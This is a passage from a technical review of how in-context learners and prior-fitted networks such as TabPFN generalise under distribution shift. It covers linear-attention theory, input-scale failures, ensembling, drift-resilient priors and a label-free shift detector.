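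With short contexts, specialised networks predicted tasks inside the training region better than ordinary least squares did, because they had a strong and correct prior. Among 480 networks, those trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the training region.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer. In their setting, the weight vectors of the pretraining tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace. They test on a subspace at an angle θ to it, and find that the error with unlimited examples is

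r × sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. For r = 5, the avoidable part is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, which is no better than always predicting zero. No amount of context removes it.

When pretraining tasks came from two perpendicular subspaces, half from each, the layer also learned every task between them, although such tasks had zero density in pretraining. For r = 5 and no noise, about 540 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1. The trained layer estimates the weight vector from the context and keeps only the part that is a linear combination of the pretraining tasks. Exact Bayesian inference would give the in-between tasks zero probability, but the layer is too simple to represent that restriction, so it effectively uses a broader prior.

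Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in larger transformers, including on cosine functions and polynomials. They suggest that many reports of extrapolation involve tasks within the span of the pretraining tasks. Span can't fully explain the results for Goddard's networks, because even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, yet networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them.

### New inputs within a familiar task

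A change in the inputs alone normally leaves the exact posterior unchanged, so if a network's predictions deteriorate more than the exact posterior's, the excess is error in imitating that posterior. Kwon and colleagues report a theoretical result by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) that a trained linear-attention layer tolerates new weight vectors and new query inputs, but not a new distribution of context inputs.

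The layer's formula explains why. Suppose pretraining inputs have variance 1 in every direction and pretraining tasks point in all directions. The layer then estimates the weight vector w, in the limit of long contexts, as

ŵ = (1/m) Σ xᵢyᵢ = [(1/m) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ] w,

where m is the number of examples and the noise has averaged out. The bracket approaches the identity matrix if the inputs have variance 1, and ŵ approaches w. If the standard deviation of the inputs doubles, the bracket approaches four times the identity, and every prediction is four times too large. A longer context only makes the wrong answer more precise. Least squares would divide by the actual covariance of the inputs and be right. Changing only the query leaves the bracket alone, which is why the layer can tolerate it.

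Full transformers can do better. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments by Garg and colleagues in which transformers were fairly robust to several shifts, including some in the inputs. But Hülskamp and colleagues found the same type of weakness in PFNs. They multiplied all the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and kept the distribution of relations the same, so the posterior predictive under the training prior was still the right target. The gap in log loss between the PFN and the sampled posterior widened with the multiplier at every context size from 64 examples up. At 4,096 examples, the gap exceeded the sampled posterior's excess loss over a predictor that knew the true relation, which means the PFN's imperfect imitation added more loss than the remaining uncertainty about the task.

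For TabPFN, the input density doesn't cancel even from the exact posterior, because the same causal graph generates the inputs and the output.

Averaging several independently pretrained PFNs can remove part of the imitation error. The expected log loss of the average prediction is never higher than the mean loss of its members, and it is lower wherever they disagree. On 30 real classification datasets, ensembles of four or eight networks improved the log predictive score by 1.7% to 3.1%. Disagreement between members can be measured without labels, but it can't reveal errors that all the members share. Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on datasets outside the prior.

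### Tables whose relations change over time

According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), networks of this kind have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. These benchmark results provide little evidence about accuracy under shift. In the comparison described earlier, XGBoost stayed ahead of the older TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the robustness of these models as underexplored, and it covers only three datasets.

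Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, trace the weakness to pretraining. In the synthetic tasks, the context and queries come from the same process, so the network never has to predict for a population that differs from its examples. If the relation between inputs and outputs changes over time and the queries come later than the context, the exact posterior predictive is wrong as well, because its prior rules out such a change.

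*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changes the prior so that the relation between features and label drifts within each synthetic table. A second causal model takes time as its input and shifts some of the connections in the causal model that generates the data. The network receives the time of every example and learns to extrapolate the drift. If a hospital's readmission rate was 10%, 12% and 14% in three successive years, a model that ignores the dates would predict about 12% for the fourth year, while a prior that includes steady drift supports a prediction closer to 16%.

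On 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, the method's accuracy on later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baselines. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was 0.832, compared with 0.786. The baselines included XGBoost and the unmodified TabPFN. The pretraining distribution included conditional shift, so the network could treat it as an ordinary task.

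The gain depends on whether the adapted prior resembles the actual shift. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same network on 14 datasets with other kinds of shift, mostly changes in the inputs or in the domain the data came from. The shift still seriously hurt accuracy on every dataset where it had done so before, and the adapted prior made results worse on three image datasets. These results are compatible with Helli's, since the network had learned to extrapolate trends over time and these datasets had no such trends.

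Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend running a detector before any adaptation. Their method briefly fine-tunes the network's output layers to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still fitting a small set of labelled source examples. If the two aims conflict, the batch probably resembles the source, so the method raises an alarm only when the network can do both easily. The alarm threshold is calibrated on K batches known to come from the source, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level plus 1/(K + 1), as long as the user fixes the settings in advance.

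Their detection theorem covers only very severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it, though the mechanism behind it appeared on nine. The detector also uses no target labels, so by the two-worlds argument it can't detect a change in p(y|x) alone.
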